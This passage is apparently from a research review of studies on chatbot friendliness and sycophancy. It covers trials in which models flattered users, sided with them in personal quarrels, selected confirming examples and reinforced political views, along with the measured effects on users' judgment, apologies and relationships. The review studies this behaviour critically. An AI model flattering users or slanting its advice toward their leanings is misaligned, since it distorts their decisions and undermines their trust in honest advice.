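These figures depend on several assumptions. The "harm" combines two trends in people's ratings, and the trial found no accompanying loss of health. The classification uses only the direction of each trend, so a person whose liking hardly fell counts the same as one who came to detest the chatbot. Wanting is measured by the weekly sadness question, so feelings about the end of the study could put people in the dependency group.

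The estimate is also imprecise. With about 800 people in each group, the margin of error on a five-point difference is roughly four points, so the true number could be anywhere from one in 11 to one in more than 100. The estimate doesn't measure how many people become dependent by using a friendly chatbot instead of none, because the comparison group also talked to a chatbot every day.

### What the random assignment covers

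Each person was randomly assigned a level of chatbot friendliness, a conversation topic and a chatbot with or without memory. Dropout was low and similar across groups. Memory had little effect on most outcomes, though people whose chatbot remembered them were slightly more likely to see it as a friend.

Participants were not randomly assigned to one session or a month of sessions. They came from the same pool, but people who sign up for four weeks of daily sessions may differ from people who sign up for a single session. The higher rate of goodbyes after a month and the better emotional health of the policy group both depend on this weaker comparison.

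Some of the most worrying results reflect differences among the participants rather than effects of the chatbot. People who already used AI heavily reported 11 points more separation distress than people who had rarely or never used it. Lonelier people found the chatbot less engaging but were more interested in future AI companionship. Kirk and colleagues ran 104 tests of whether any group responded more strongly than others to a friendly chatbot on emotional topics, and none was significant after correction.

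Llama 3.1 70B is small and old by the standards of late 2026. The researchers needed an open model because adding a steering vector requires access to the activations, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't give to the public. A more capable model might stay interesting for longer, and a better memory might have a larger effect than summaries did, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to newer models. The directions are more likely to carry over, since people were reacting largely to the chatbot's tone, and the typical 2025 model's tone was within the range of the trial. Changing the friendliness of a single model also isolates its effect better than comparing two commercial models, which would differ in many other ways.

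### The ChatGPT trial

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, ran another four-week trial, a collaboration between the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The 981 participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, practical topics or whatever they liked. None of these conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on AI or problematic use of it.

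An earlier analysis was more favorable to the voice modes. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) summarizes it as finding that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users who had spent the same amount of time with the chatbot. Holding time constant can undo the benefit of random assignment, because the condition may itself affect how long people talk. Suppose an engaging voice keeps mildly lonely people talking for an hour a day, while only very lonely people type for that long. Comparing people with equal hours then means comparing the mildly lonely with the very lonely, which makes the voice look beneficial.

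Neither trial found an effect of the chatbot's manner on health or social life. Their results differ on attachment, but the ChatGPT trial was less likely to detect an effect. With about 327 people per mode, it could detect an effect of around 0.2 standard deviations but not one much smaller. Its conditions also differed less neatly in friendliness. The engaging voice showed more emotional behavior than the neutral one, but ChatGPT showed even more in text.

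The trial also lost many more people. Phang and colleagues recruited 2,539 and kept 981, or 39%, after withdrawals and exclusions. If a condition drove away a certain kind of person, the groups were no longer comparable at the end. On average, those who remained became less lonely over the month and socialized less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT contributed to either change.

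### Why heavy users fare worse

In the ChatGPT trial, most people used the chatbot for little more than the required five minutes a day. The clearest finding was that the few who used it far more ended the month with less social contact, more emotional dependence and more problematic use, regardless of condition. The correlation between total time and change in social contact was −.22, so time accounts for about 5% of the variation between people in that change.

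People chose how long to talk, and their reasons could explain the result. Someone whose relationship has just ended may spend more evenings with ChatGPT and see fewer friends, but they would have seen fewer friends that month anyway. Psychologists call this self-selection, because people's own circumstances lead them into the heavy-use group. The correlation could appear whether ChatGPT harmed heavy users, had no effect on them, or gave them some comfort.

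People who had less social contact at the start of the trial went on to use the chatbot slightly more (r = −.09), which is direct evidence of self-selection. Adjusting for the starting level helps, and more time with the chatbot was still linked to less social contact after this adjustment. But no adjustment can remove the effect of an unmeasured event during the trial, such as one in the second week that the questionnaires don't cover.

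Phang and colleagues ran automated classifiers over conversations from ordinary ChatGPT users to look for emotional signs such as seeking support or expressing affection. Most of these signs were 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations as in text. But when the trial assigned people to voice or text at random, there was no clear difference of this kind. The gap among ordinary users therefore appears to arise because people who want an emotional conversation choose voice.

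Emotional use is also concentrated in a small group. Among about 6,000 heavy users of the voice mode, most almost never showed a given sign of it, while a few showed that sign in more than half of their conversations. An average over all users, including the averages in both trials, could therefore miss serious effects on a few people.

Following people for longer can show which change comes first. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* describes research that surveyed the same people every few months. Those who felt more isolated tended to use chatbots more for company four months later, and those who used them more tended to feel more isolated afterwards. The second finding makes harm more plausible, and the researchers accounted for events such as moving house or breaking up. But they didn't assign chatbot use at random, so people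 who turned to chatbots may already have been growing more isolated.

Even if heavy use were proven to affect people, the effect would come from the time they spent. It would be evidence about a model's character only if something in the model's manner led people to talk to it for longer. There is one hint of this in the ChatGPT trial, where the most common condition among the heaviest tenth of users was the engaging voice with no set topic.

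### Emotional support from a partner people didn't choose

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, August 2026) examined people's preference for AI or human support separately from the support they received. Participants recalled an emotional experience and said whether they would rather share it with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then assigned them to one or the other, largely at random, for a five-minute text conversation. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the next, and both the AI and the strangers had instructions to be supportive.

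Of the 944 people in the final analysis, 616 had asked for the AI. Among these, those who got it rated the conversation as more empathetic, enjoyable and satisfying than those who got a stranger. Among the 328 who had asked for a human, the AI and the stranger received similar ratings, although those who got the AI were somewhat more satisfied. A judge model found no difference in empathy between the AI's replies to the two groups, so some people responded better than others to the same behavior from the same models.

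Shi and colleagues attribute this to people getting what they chose. But people who ask for an AI differ from people who ask for a human. Those who asked for the AI had expected it to be much less judgmental, for example, and may have liked it more even if no one had asked what they preferred. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to give some people a choice and assign others with the same preference without asking them.

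After the conversation, the researchers asked people whom they would choose next time. Among those who had talked to the AI, 70% chose an AI, compared with 68% before the conversation. Among those who had talked to a stranger, the share fell from 62% to 46%. Shi and colleagues conclude that using AI for support makes people want more of it, but the changes suggest that, in these experiments, the difference came mostly from kind strangers drawing people toward humans.

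The longer-term evidence comes from the ChatGPT trial, which also asked people whether they would discuss personal issues with an AI. Over the month, the share who said they would rose from 32% to 43% among people assigned to personal topics and from 25% to 34% among those with free choice of topic. It stayed at about 20% among those assigned to practical topics. However, the groups were already up to 11 points apart before the first conversation, more than random assignment would normally produce. This may have happened because people who disliked the idea of confiding in a chatbot dropped out of the group that had to do so. The effect of personal topics remained after Shi and colleagues adjusted for these starting differences.

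Kirk and colleagues found much the same in a trial with far less dropout. Talking about emotions instead of policy raised people's intention to seek AI companionship by 7.4 points, slightly more than a friendly chatbot did. It also raised their reliance on the chatbot about three times as much as a friendly chatbot did. Outside a trial, users mostly choose the topic themselves, whereas the chatbot's friendliness is set by its developers.

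## Flattering advice about personal conflicts and relationships

A chatbot can be warm while telling you that you were wrong. In the month-long trial, the steering vector's friendlier settings were also more sycophantic. Cheng and colleagues varied warmth and agreement separately and found that agreement, not warmth, changed how people saw a quarrel. Their study, published in Science in March 2026, included three experiments with 2,405 people.

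### How often models take the user's side

Before the experiments, the researchers measured how often 11 models endorse what a user has done. GPT-4o acted as judge and sorted each reply into one of four categories: it explicitly endorsed the user's action, explicitly rejected it, endorsed it only by implication, or took no position. Only the first two count toward the score:

endorsement rate = endorsed / (endorsed + rejected)

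The researchers left out the other two categories because even people had trouble telling them apart. Two annotators agreed on 49% of replies when using all four categories, and on 84% when choosing between clear endorsement and clear rejection.

The models replied to three sets of prompts. For the Reddit posts, they gave only a verdict for or against the writer.

| Prompts | Number | People's endorsement rate | Models' average |
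|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | 87% |
| Reddit posts that readers had judged against the writer | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements describing harmful or dubious actions | 6,560 | not measured | 47% |

The best-known result is that models affirm users 49% more often than people do. That figure appears to be a gap in percentage points, although Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* presents it as a model being 49% more likely to affirm you. On the general requests, models affirmed users 87% of the time and people did 39% of the time, a gap of 48 points, so the models' rate was more than twice as high.

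The rate also excludes most replies, because between 57% and 86% of each model's replies to the general requests, and 68% of people's, took no explicit side. Across all replies, the models endorsed the user's action 25% of the time and rejected it 3% of the time, while people endorsed it 12% of the time and rejected it 19% of the time. The models' sycophancy therefore consists at least as much of withholding criticism as of giving praise.

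The Reddit result is weak evidence, by itself, that models lean toward the user. People's rate is zero by design, and a model that answered at random would score 50%, so an average of 51% shows only that models often disagree with the forum. According to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, individual models ranged from 18% for Gemini to 79% for Qwen. Yet Qwen had the lowest rate of all the models, 22%, on the harmful actions. It may have tended to pick one of the two verdict labels regardless of the post, like the models that favored one option in gambles whatever it offered. A preference for one label can't fully explain the result, though, because the average was 56% when the models answered the same posts in their own words.

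### Strangers or friends as the standard

The human replies to the general requests came from professional columnists and popular Reddit comments. The writers did not know the person asking, and a friend might have been kinder.

In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a comment that Science published in July 2026, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University accepts that the experiments show flattery affecting people. But Meng objects that highly rated online comments may not reflect how people respond to one another in real life, where they flatter too (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*).

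In a reply with the same title, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, the researchers agree that no single group of people is the right standard, because users treat a chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider, sometimes all at once. They chose people with no stake in the conflict because many users expect an AI to be neutral. They got similar results when they used the judgments of paid online workers instead. They write that it is an open question whether friends would side with the user more or less than strangers do.

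This dispute affects how sycophantic the models look, since a model could flatter people more than a columnist does but less than a best friend does. The experiments compare two chatbots with each other, so the dispute doesn't affect them.

Meng also warns that a less sycophantic AI might seem less empathetic and be less pleasant to use. According to the reply, a warm style didn't account for the effects on people's judgment, so a developer could in principle remove the flattery without making the AI less warm. This only partly answers Meng's concern, because participants rated the less flattering chatbot lower.

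### Three experiments on a quarrel

In the first experiment, 804 people read one of four conflicts adapted from Reddit and imagined being the writer. In one, a man announces his wife's pregnancy to his family while they are staying with his brother, whose wife had a miscarriage three weeks earlier. Reddit's readers had judged all four writers to be in the wrong, and GPT-4o had judged them to be in the right. Each participant then read a reply that said the writer was either right or wrong. Half of the replies were written plainly, and half sounded like a close friend, with openings such as "Hey there".

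The second experiment also used written scenarios, but people were told that the reply came from either a human or an AI. The third was the live chat about people's own conflicts.

People who received flattering replies were more convinced that they were in the right, by 62% in the first experiment, 43% in the second and 25% in the chat. They were also 10% to 28% less willing to make amends. Neither the style of the reply nor the label "AI" significantly changed these effects.

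Percentages are an awkward way to describe ratings from 1 to 7, because they would change if the scale started at 0. The averages are easier to interpret. Those below are approximate because they are calculated from the differences and percentages the researchers reported for the first and third experiments.

| Average rating from 1 to 7 | Chatbot took the other side | Chatbot took the user's side |
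|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right", invented conflict | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| "I was in the right", own conflict | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| Willingness to make amends, invented conflict | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| Willingness to make amends, own conflict | 4.9 | 4.4 |

### Why the effects were smaller in the live chat

Judging by the confidence intervals, the effect on people's belief that they were right was about 1.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.6 in the chat. The effect on making amends was about 0.9 and 0.3, respectively.

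The flattered groups ended up about equally sure of themselves in both experiments (5.3 and 5.2). Most of the difference between the experiments comes from the people whose chatbot criticized them. Readers of an invented conflict largely accepted the criticism, but people with a conflict of their own resisted it. This is to be expected, because the readers had only a paragraph to go on and no reason to defend what happened, whereas people in a real quarrel have usually made up their minds already and know many details that the chatbot doesn't.

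The conflicts also differed. Readers on Reddit had condemned the behavior in the invented ones, while the researchers selected real ones that were minor and ambiguous, such as not inviting a sibling to a party. More than half of the people they recruited for the chat couldn't take part because they had no conflict close enough to one of the four types. In an ambiguous conflict, people can reasonably think they were partly in the right, even after hearing the case against them.

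The experiments' results on making amends differed mostly among people whose chatbot had flattered them. Those with a real conflict were still fairly willing to apologize (4.4), more so than those who had only imagined one (3.7). People with a real conflict may have cared about keeping a friend or partner, whoever was to blame. The experiments can't confirm this, since they involved different people and different quarrels.

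The live chat is the better guide to ordinary use. Its flattering version endorsed users' actions at a similar rate to two commercial models, GPT-4o and GPT-5, when the researchers gave them the same conversations to continue. But the researchers told the other version to treat the user's behavior as unjustified and morally unacceptable, so criticism may explain part of the gap between the two versions.

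### From "I should apologize" to an apology

The researchers measured willingness to make amends with three statements: that the person should apologize, should do something to make things better, and should change certain aspects of themselves. These are opinions about what a person should do, and many people who think they should apologize never do. Some participants may also have apologized before the study, because the conflicts were in the past.

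Nobody checked whether people contacted the other person afterwards. A rough estimate is possible from the correlation of about .47 that psychologists find between people's specific intentions and their actions. If that holds here, and flattery affects apologies only by changing intentions, an effect of 0.26 standard deviations on intentions would become one of about 0.12 on conduct:

0.26 × 0.47 ≈ 0.12

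The true figure could well be lower, since "I should apologize" is less specific than the intentions in that research.

Besides giving ratings, participants wrote letters to the other party. The Decoder reports that 75% of those with the critical chatbot apologized or admitted fault in their letters, compared with 50% of those with the flattering one. Writing an apology takes more effort than agreeing with a statement about apologizing. But in the first experiment, at least, the other party was a character in a story, so participants risked nothing by apologizing.

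In the live conversations, fewer than 10% of the flattering chatbot's replies raised the other person's point of view, while the critical version raised it much more often. Flattery could work by keeping people's attention on their own side of the story. If so, a chatbot might do some good just by asking how the sister felt about not being invited, without judging anyone. The experiments didn't test this.

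### Trust, objectivity and warning labels

After the live chat, people trusted the flattering version more than the critical one, both as a capable system (by 8%) and as a moral one (by 9%). They were also 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions.

Participants didn't seem to notice that the flattering chatbot was biased. When they described the chatbot in their own words, 7% of users of the flattering version mentioned that it was objective or unbiased, compared with 8% of users of the critical one. In the second experiment, people who thought the adviser was more objective were also more affected by flattery. But people who are persuaded by a favorable verdict may call the adviser objective for that reason, so this result doesn't show that a reputation for neutrality makes flattery more powerful.

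If people were affected because they mistook flattery for a neutral opinion, a warning should help. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this with 2,610 people who discussed a real conflict with the same kind of flattering chatbot. Three groups saw a banner above the chat throughout. The first group's banner only identified the chatbot as an AI. The second group's also warned that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The third group's included both messages and added that such agreement had been shown to harm relationships and wellbeing. A fourth group saw no banner.

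The simple AI label had no detectable effect. Both warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot's morality, by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations, and made people slightly less inclined to use it again. But people who saw a warning felt just as understood by the chatbot as people who didn't. The warnings also did not significantly reduce people's conviction that they were in the right or increase their willingness to make amends.

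The warnings could have had a small effect on people's belief that they were right. For the strongest warning, the confidence interval includes reductions of up to 0.20 standard deviations. That is more than the 0.15 the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect worth caring about, but only about a third of the effect of flattery in the earlier live chat. For the same warning, the evidence against an effect on making amends is stronger, because the interval excludes improvements of more than 0.09.

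A warning can evidently change what users think of a chatbot without much changing the chatbot's effect on them. This matters because some legislative proposals rely on such labels to protect people. The researchers suggest that flattery may work by making people feel understood, a feeling the warnings didn't change, or that people accept that a bias exists but assume it affects others.

### Three weeks of advice

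In Stanford (2026), the university's own report of the Science study, Cheng worries that people will lose the skills to deal with difficult social situations, which no single conversation could show. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) looked for slower changes in people's relationships in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. Their five studies had 3,075 participants, 1,364 of them in a three-week randomized trial.

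The trial had four groups. Participants in three groups had 12 conversations each with a version of GPT-4o, and all three versions had the same instructions about tone. The flattering version agreed with users and supported their views. The neutral version offered several perspectives without taking sides. Because models tend to flatter even without being told to, the researchers added a second step that removed any remaining validation from the neutral version's replies. The challenging version questioned users' reasoning and gave counterarguments. The fourth group used no AI and only answered surveys at the beginning and end.

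Participants chose their topics from a list of 16, most of which involved a questionable choice, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers wanted situations in which uncritical support could cause harm, so the trial probably overstates the effect of flattery on people who mostly use chatbots for low-stakes requests, such as recipes.

The table compares the flattering version with the neutral one.

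| Outcome | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction with real-life social interactions | −0.20 |
| Inclination to ask the AI for advice, relative to friends and family | +0.19 |
| Time spent with other people | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by other people | −0.08 (not significant) |
| Intellectual humility | +0.01 (not significant) |
| Rating oneself above the average person | +0.06 (not significant) |

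These effects are small. Average satisfaction was 5.51 out of 7 with the flattering version and 5.70 with the neutral one. A randomly chosen person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than one from the flattering group about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. People still preferred to take their problems to friends and family, but the flattering version reduced that preference by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale.

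Ibrahim and colleagues named four main outcomes in advance, and only the preference for advice showed a clear difference. The other three were feeling understood by people, humility, and seeing oneself as better than others. Satisfaction was an exploratory measure. Its result held after correction for multiple comparisons, but it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

It is also unclear which way satisfaction moved, because the group without AI didn't take the weekly surveys that measured it. The flattering version may have made people less satisfied with their social lives, which would be more worrying, or the neutral version may have made them more satisfied, for instance by helping them see a friend's point of view.

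### Why friends might seem less satisfying

A further experiment with 1,099 people tested one possible explanation, that flattery makes people think worse of those they quarrel with. A single conversation with a flattering chatbot didn't make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with a neutral one.

Their preferred explanation is that the flattering version raised the standard for feeling understood. People who talked to the neutral version felt 0.56 points more understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, compared with 0.13 points for those who talked to the flattering version. In a statistical analysis, this smaller gap accounted for 41% of the effect on satisfaction.

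That percentage deserves some caution because the trial couldn't randomly assign people to feel understood. Someone whose best friend was distant that month might report both a smaller gap and a less satisfying social life, regardless of what the chatbot said.

Three shorter studies make the explanation more plausible. In the first, 228 people described a personal situation and rated how much they would want different kinds of support. They wanted much more understanding and validation from someone close to them than from an AI (differences of 0.77 and 0.64 standard deviations), but about as much practical advice from either. In the second, 391 people discussed a personal situation with a flattering or a neutral chatbot. The flattering chatbot gave them more of the understanding and validation that people look for in friends, but no more useful information than the neutral one did.

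The third study asked 592 people to name someone they would normally turn to for advice. Those who talked to the flattering chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand them than those who talked to the neutral one (a difference of 0.18 standard deviations). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through (0.26 standard deviations). If that feeling led people to skip talking to a friend, flattery could gradually reduce how much people confide in each other. But this study measured only expectations, and the three-week trial found no drop in time spent with others.

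Participants in the trial felt more understood by the flattering chatbot as the weeks went on, even though it remembered nothing between conversations. But in the month-long trial of friendliness, people felt less understood by the friendly chatbots over time. People may tire of warmth sooner than they tire of agreement, but this is a guess, because the trials also differed in their models, topics and schedules. Neither trial found that the more appealing version improved people's emotional wellbeing.

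### Given the choice

In the last of the five studies, 500 people exchanged three messages with each of the three versions, without knowing which was which, and then chose the one they would most like to continue with. Of these people, 54.6% chose the flattering version, compared with the third expected by chance. The order in which they tried the versions made no difference.

Three messages are hardly enough to judge a chatbot's advice, though they are enough to tell whether it is pleasant. Other studies are more mixed on how much flattery users want. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) notes that more agreement doesn't always increase trust, because the effect depends on the task and on how the model expresses agreement.

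People who picked the flattering version tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice, and less likely than those who picked the challenging version to say that it gave the most objective advice. In the earlier live chat, where each person talked to only one chatbot, people called the flattering version objective about as often as the critical one. Trying several versions side by side may help people recognize flattery, but more than half of those who did so still preferred the flattering version.

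## Flattering advice and thirty economic decisions

Most of the experiments on quarrels compared one chatbot with another, so they don't show what people would have thought without AI. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) studied decisions about money, risk and fairness, and included a group with no chatbot. An ordinary chatbot favored whatever people already leaned toward. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions made more similar choices after talking to it.

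### Ten decisions per person

In March 2026, 1,510 US adults each faced ten decisions, picked at random from a set of 30 that economists use to study choice. Some had a correct answer, such as working out a tax bill. Others depended on values or tastes, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger or how to divide savings between a bank account and a stock fund. Most of the decisions could affect participants' pay. Conlon and Schwardmann took the set from an earlier study so that they couldn't pick tasks to suit a particular result.

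Before each decision, people said which way they were leaning, for example toward giving the stranger "little or nothing" or "a substantial amount". A random draw then determined whether they decided immediately, talked to an ordinary chatbot for about three minutes, or talked to a more flattering one. Everyone experienced all three conditions over the ten decisions. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 and had the same instructions, except for one extra sentence instructing the flattering version to help people feel confident in their leaning. Each chat began with a prepared, editable message stating the person's leaning.

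### Measuring the gap

Suppose the decision is a number from 0 to 100. Without AI, people who lean high choose 60 on average and people who lean low choose 40, a gap of 20. After a chat, they choose 57 and 43, a gap of 14:

change in gap = (57 − 43) − (60 − 40) = −6

If the chatbot had pushed people further in the direction they were leaning, the gap would have widened instead, perhaps to 63 and 37. The overall average is 50 in every case, so a researcher who ignored people's leanings would see no effect.

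Conlon and Schwardmann measured the gap in units of one standard deviation of the choices people made without a chat. If that standard deviation were 30 points in the invented example, the gap would have narrowed by 0.2 standard deviations.

### A slanted chatbot that brought people together

To measure sycophancy, the researchers listed 201 arguments that could come up in the tasks and had Claude Sonnet 4 mark which ones the chatbot raised in each of about 10,000 conversations. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when it supported the person's leaning than when it opposed it. An argument's merits don't depend on who is asking, so this gap is good evidence of a slant. In the average conversation, 62% of the chatbot's arguments supported the person's leaning and 38% opposed it. Research assistants who checked a sample of conversations agreed with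 Claude about 79% of the time, slightly more often than they agreed with one another.

Even so, talking to the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations. That is about a fifth of the gap without a chat, which was just over one standard deviation. The two groups moved toward each other by similar amounts. The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, although many of the individual results were too imprecise to be strong evidence on their own. It showed some sign of widening only in the task about how much people would pay for coffee, and one such result in 30 could easily be chance.

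The more flattering chatbot had a much stronger slant, with 77% of its arguments supporting the user's leaning. The gap was almost the same as without AI (−0.03 standard deviations, not significant), so the extra flattery canceled most of the narrowing but didn't widen the gap.

A narrower gap isn't always an improvement. The advice helped in tasks with a correct answer, where people who talked to the ordinary chatbot made somewhat smaller errors (by 0.12 standard deviations). But a generous person and a thrifty one have good reasons to give a stranger different amounts, and advice that brings their choices closer could leave both with a choice that suits them less. After the chat, people were more confident that they had made the best decision for themselves, but you would expect flattery to raise confidence too. Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that current AI advice tends to improve judgment.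 Their evidence is good for the tasks with correct answers but weak for the rest.

### What 249 experts expected

The researchers described the experiment to 249 experts, mostly in economics, psychology and computer science, and asked what would happen if the chatbot was sycophantic. Most (82.3%) predicted that it would widen the gap. Most of those who correctly predicted a narrower gap did so for a different reason. They thought obvious flattery would backfire and make people reconsider, in which case more flattery should have narrowed the gap further. Only 2.4% of the experts predicted both that the ordinary chatbot would narrow the gap and that flattery would work against this. The researchers drew attention to sycophancy just before asking for predictions, which may have made the experts more pessimistic.

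A model's replies can show a trait without having the effect that the trait suggests. The ordinary chatbot's replies were agreeable and flattering in all 30 tasks, and anyone who judged it by reading them could make the same mistake of inferring that they entrenched people's leanings.

Across tasks and chatbots, though, each additional ten percentage points of supporting arguments was associated with about 0.11 standard deviations less narrowing. Ratings of the text can therefore help a developer predict which of two versions will push users harder toward their own leanings. But a developer can't tell from the ratings whether either version leaves users further toward those leanings than they would have been without it, because that depends on what people do without a chatbot.

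### How people could discount the slant

Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that people expect a chatbot to take their side, so they allow for that bias and still learn from its advice. Readers of job references do something similar when they treat "good" as faint praise.

Their mathematical model shows how this could work. Return to the people who would choose 60 and 40 on their own, and suppose that the chatbot's information points to 50. The chatbot shifts its advice 5 points toward each person's leaning, so it suggests 55 to one group and 45 to the other. Both groups expect a slant of 5 points and remove it, which brings them back to 50. If they then give the advice a weight of 30% and their own view a weight of 70%, they choose:

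0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 50 = 57

0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 50 = 43

The gap is 14, just as it would have been with unbiased advice. A slant of 10 points would also make no difference if people expected 10. What matters is the part of the slant they don't expect:

change in gap = w × [2 × (actual slant − expected slant) − original gap]

Here w is the weight people give to the advice. The 2 is there because the slant moves the two groups in opposite directions.

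If the chatbot slants its advice by 15 points while people still expect 5, they correct the advice to 60 for one group and 40 for the other. That is what each group already thought, so the gap stays at 20. This resembles what happened with the more flattering chatbot. Even the ordinary 5-point slant affects naive users, who expect none. They take 55 and 45 at face value and choose 58.5 and 41.5, which narrows the gap by 3 points instead of 6.

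But the naive users in this example still moved closer together. Advice that is less extreme than people's own views moves them toward the middle, whether or not they correct for its slant. The narrower gap is therefore consistent with people discounting the advice, but doesn't show that they did.

The best evidence that people discount the advice for its slant is that the gap narrowed more among those who used AI at least weekly, who have had more chances to learn what chatbots are like. But these people also found the conversations more useful, by 0.43 standard deviations. They may have given the advice more weight, which would narrow the gap further even if they were no better at correcting for slant.

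The researchers have firmer evidence that information mattered in some way. The gap narrowed more when the chatbot stated more facts and, in tasks with a correct answer, when it mentioned a number close to that answer. They found no sign that longer chats narrowed the gap more, or that flattery made people more receptive to criticism. The conversations differed in many ways, so comparing them can't show what caused the gap to narrow.

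### When people don't see the slant

Discounting a chatbot's evidence should be hardest for people who don't realize that the chatbot is selecting it. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested this by showing 557 people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asking them to guess the rule behind the sequence. After each guess, a chatbot gave another sequence that followed the rule. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but many people start with a narrower rule, such as even numbers that go up by two.

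Suppose you think these two rules are equally likely, and the chatbot shows you 8, 10, 12. If it had drawn the sequence at random from all those that fit the true rule, this one would be, say, ten times as likely under the narrow rule. You should then favor the narrow rule by 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%. After another such sequence, the odds would be 100 to 1. But if the chatbot picks sequences to match your guess, it would have shown you these under either rule, and you have learned nothing about which is true. If you still assumed the sequences were random, you would become nearly certain of a wrong answer, even though the rest of your reasoning was sound.

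When the chatbot gave random sequences of even numbers, 29.5% of people found the rule. With an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot, only 5.9% did, similar to the 8.4% with a chatbot told to confirm people's guesses. When the chatbot was told to be enthusiastic about people's thinking, but not which sequences to give, 11.8% found the rule, which was no worse than with the ordinary chatbot. The chatbot's choice of examples seems to have mattered more than its praise.

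This experiment had no group that worked without AI. People working on this kind of puzzle alone also tend to test sequences that fit their guess, so they might have done just as badly. The result shows that an ordinary chatbot was much less helpful than random examples, but it doesn't show that using the chatbot was worse than working alone.

In a trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, warning labels didn't reliably change people's judgments of their own quarrels, which is some evidence that people don't easily discount flattering advice. It isn't decisive, because the warnings lowered the chatbot's perceived objectivity by only 0.11 standard deviations, and such a small change in expectations might have affected judgments too little to detect.

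*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that discounting has limits. Delusional spiraling means becoming more and more certain of a false belief during a conversation. In the paper's model, a perfectly rational user who knows the chatbot's strategy is less likely to spiral than one who doesn't, but can still spiral. The paper also mentions two real users who came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but kept spiraling.

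This is compatible with Conlon and Schwardmann's result, which is an average. In their model, people correct for the typical slant, so someone whose chatbot is unusually flattering will still be misled. Sycophancy could harm a few people badly while most users' decisions move in a sensible direction. Those few would hardly affect the results of an experiment that measures average choices.

### Political opinions and the choice of comparator

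The findings on political opinions look less reassuring. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, in which short conversations with flattering chatbots made people's political attitudes more extreme and more certain. People also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

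*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a first experiment with four groups. Three discussed gun control with GPT-4o, which had instructions to validate one group's views, instructions to question another's, and no special instructions for the third. The fourth group talked to a chatbot about owning cats and dogs. This was a careful control because its members also chatted with an AI but got no advice on gun control.

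According to *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025), the validating chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme than in the control group and raised certainty by 4.04 points. The questioning chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. The chatbot without special instructions had no significant effect on extremity, which Iyer takes to mean that it wasn't sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann's results suggest that it may instead have favored people's views but also given them enough other information to offset the effect.

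The results of both studies depend heavily on what they are compared with. A positive figure below means people moved further in the direction they already favored.

| Comparison | Economic decisions (gap) | Gun control (extremity) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot and no advice | −0.22 SD | not significant |
| Flattering chatbot and no advice | −0.03 SD (not significant) | +2.7 points |
| Flattering chatbot and questioning chatbot | not tested | +5.0 points |

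Conlon and Schwardmann found that people who used the flattering chatbot ended up 0.18 standard deviations further apart than those who used the ordinary one, but no further apart than those who had no AI. The extra flattery had a real effect, but without the no-AI group, readers might have wrongly concluded that flattering AI pushes people to extremes.

The difference is largest when the comparison is with a questioning chatbot, but nearly half of the five-point difference on gun control comes from that chatbot making people more moderate. The live chat about quarrels by Cheng and colleagues used a critical chatbot for comparison, so part of its difference may also come from the comparison chatbot's effect on people.

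The right comparison depends on the decision. Someone deciding whether to ask a chatbot needs a comparison with no AI, while a developer choosing between two versions of a model needs to compare those versions. "No AI" can also mean different things. In the economic experiment, people without a chatbot decided immediately, but in ordinary life they might have searched the web or asked a friend, and either could have helped more than the chatbot did.

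The comparator can't fully explain the different effects of the flattering chatbots, because their effects differed even when compared with no advice. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that flattery may be more powerful on subjects tied to identity, such as politics. The instructions also differed, and the political chatbot may have been more one-sided.

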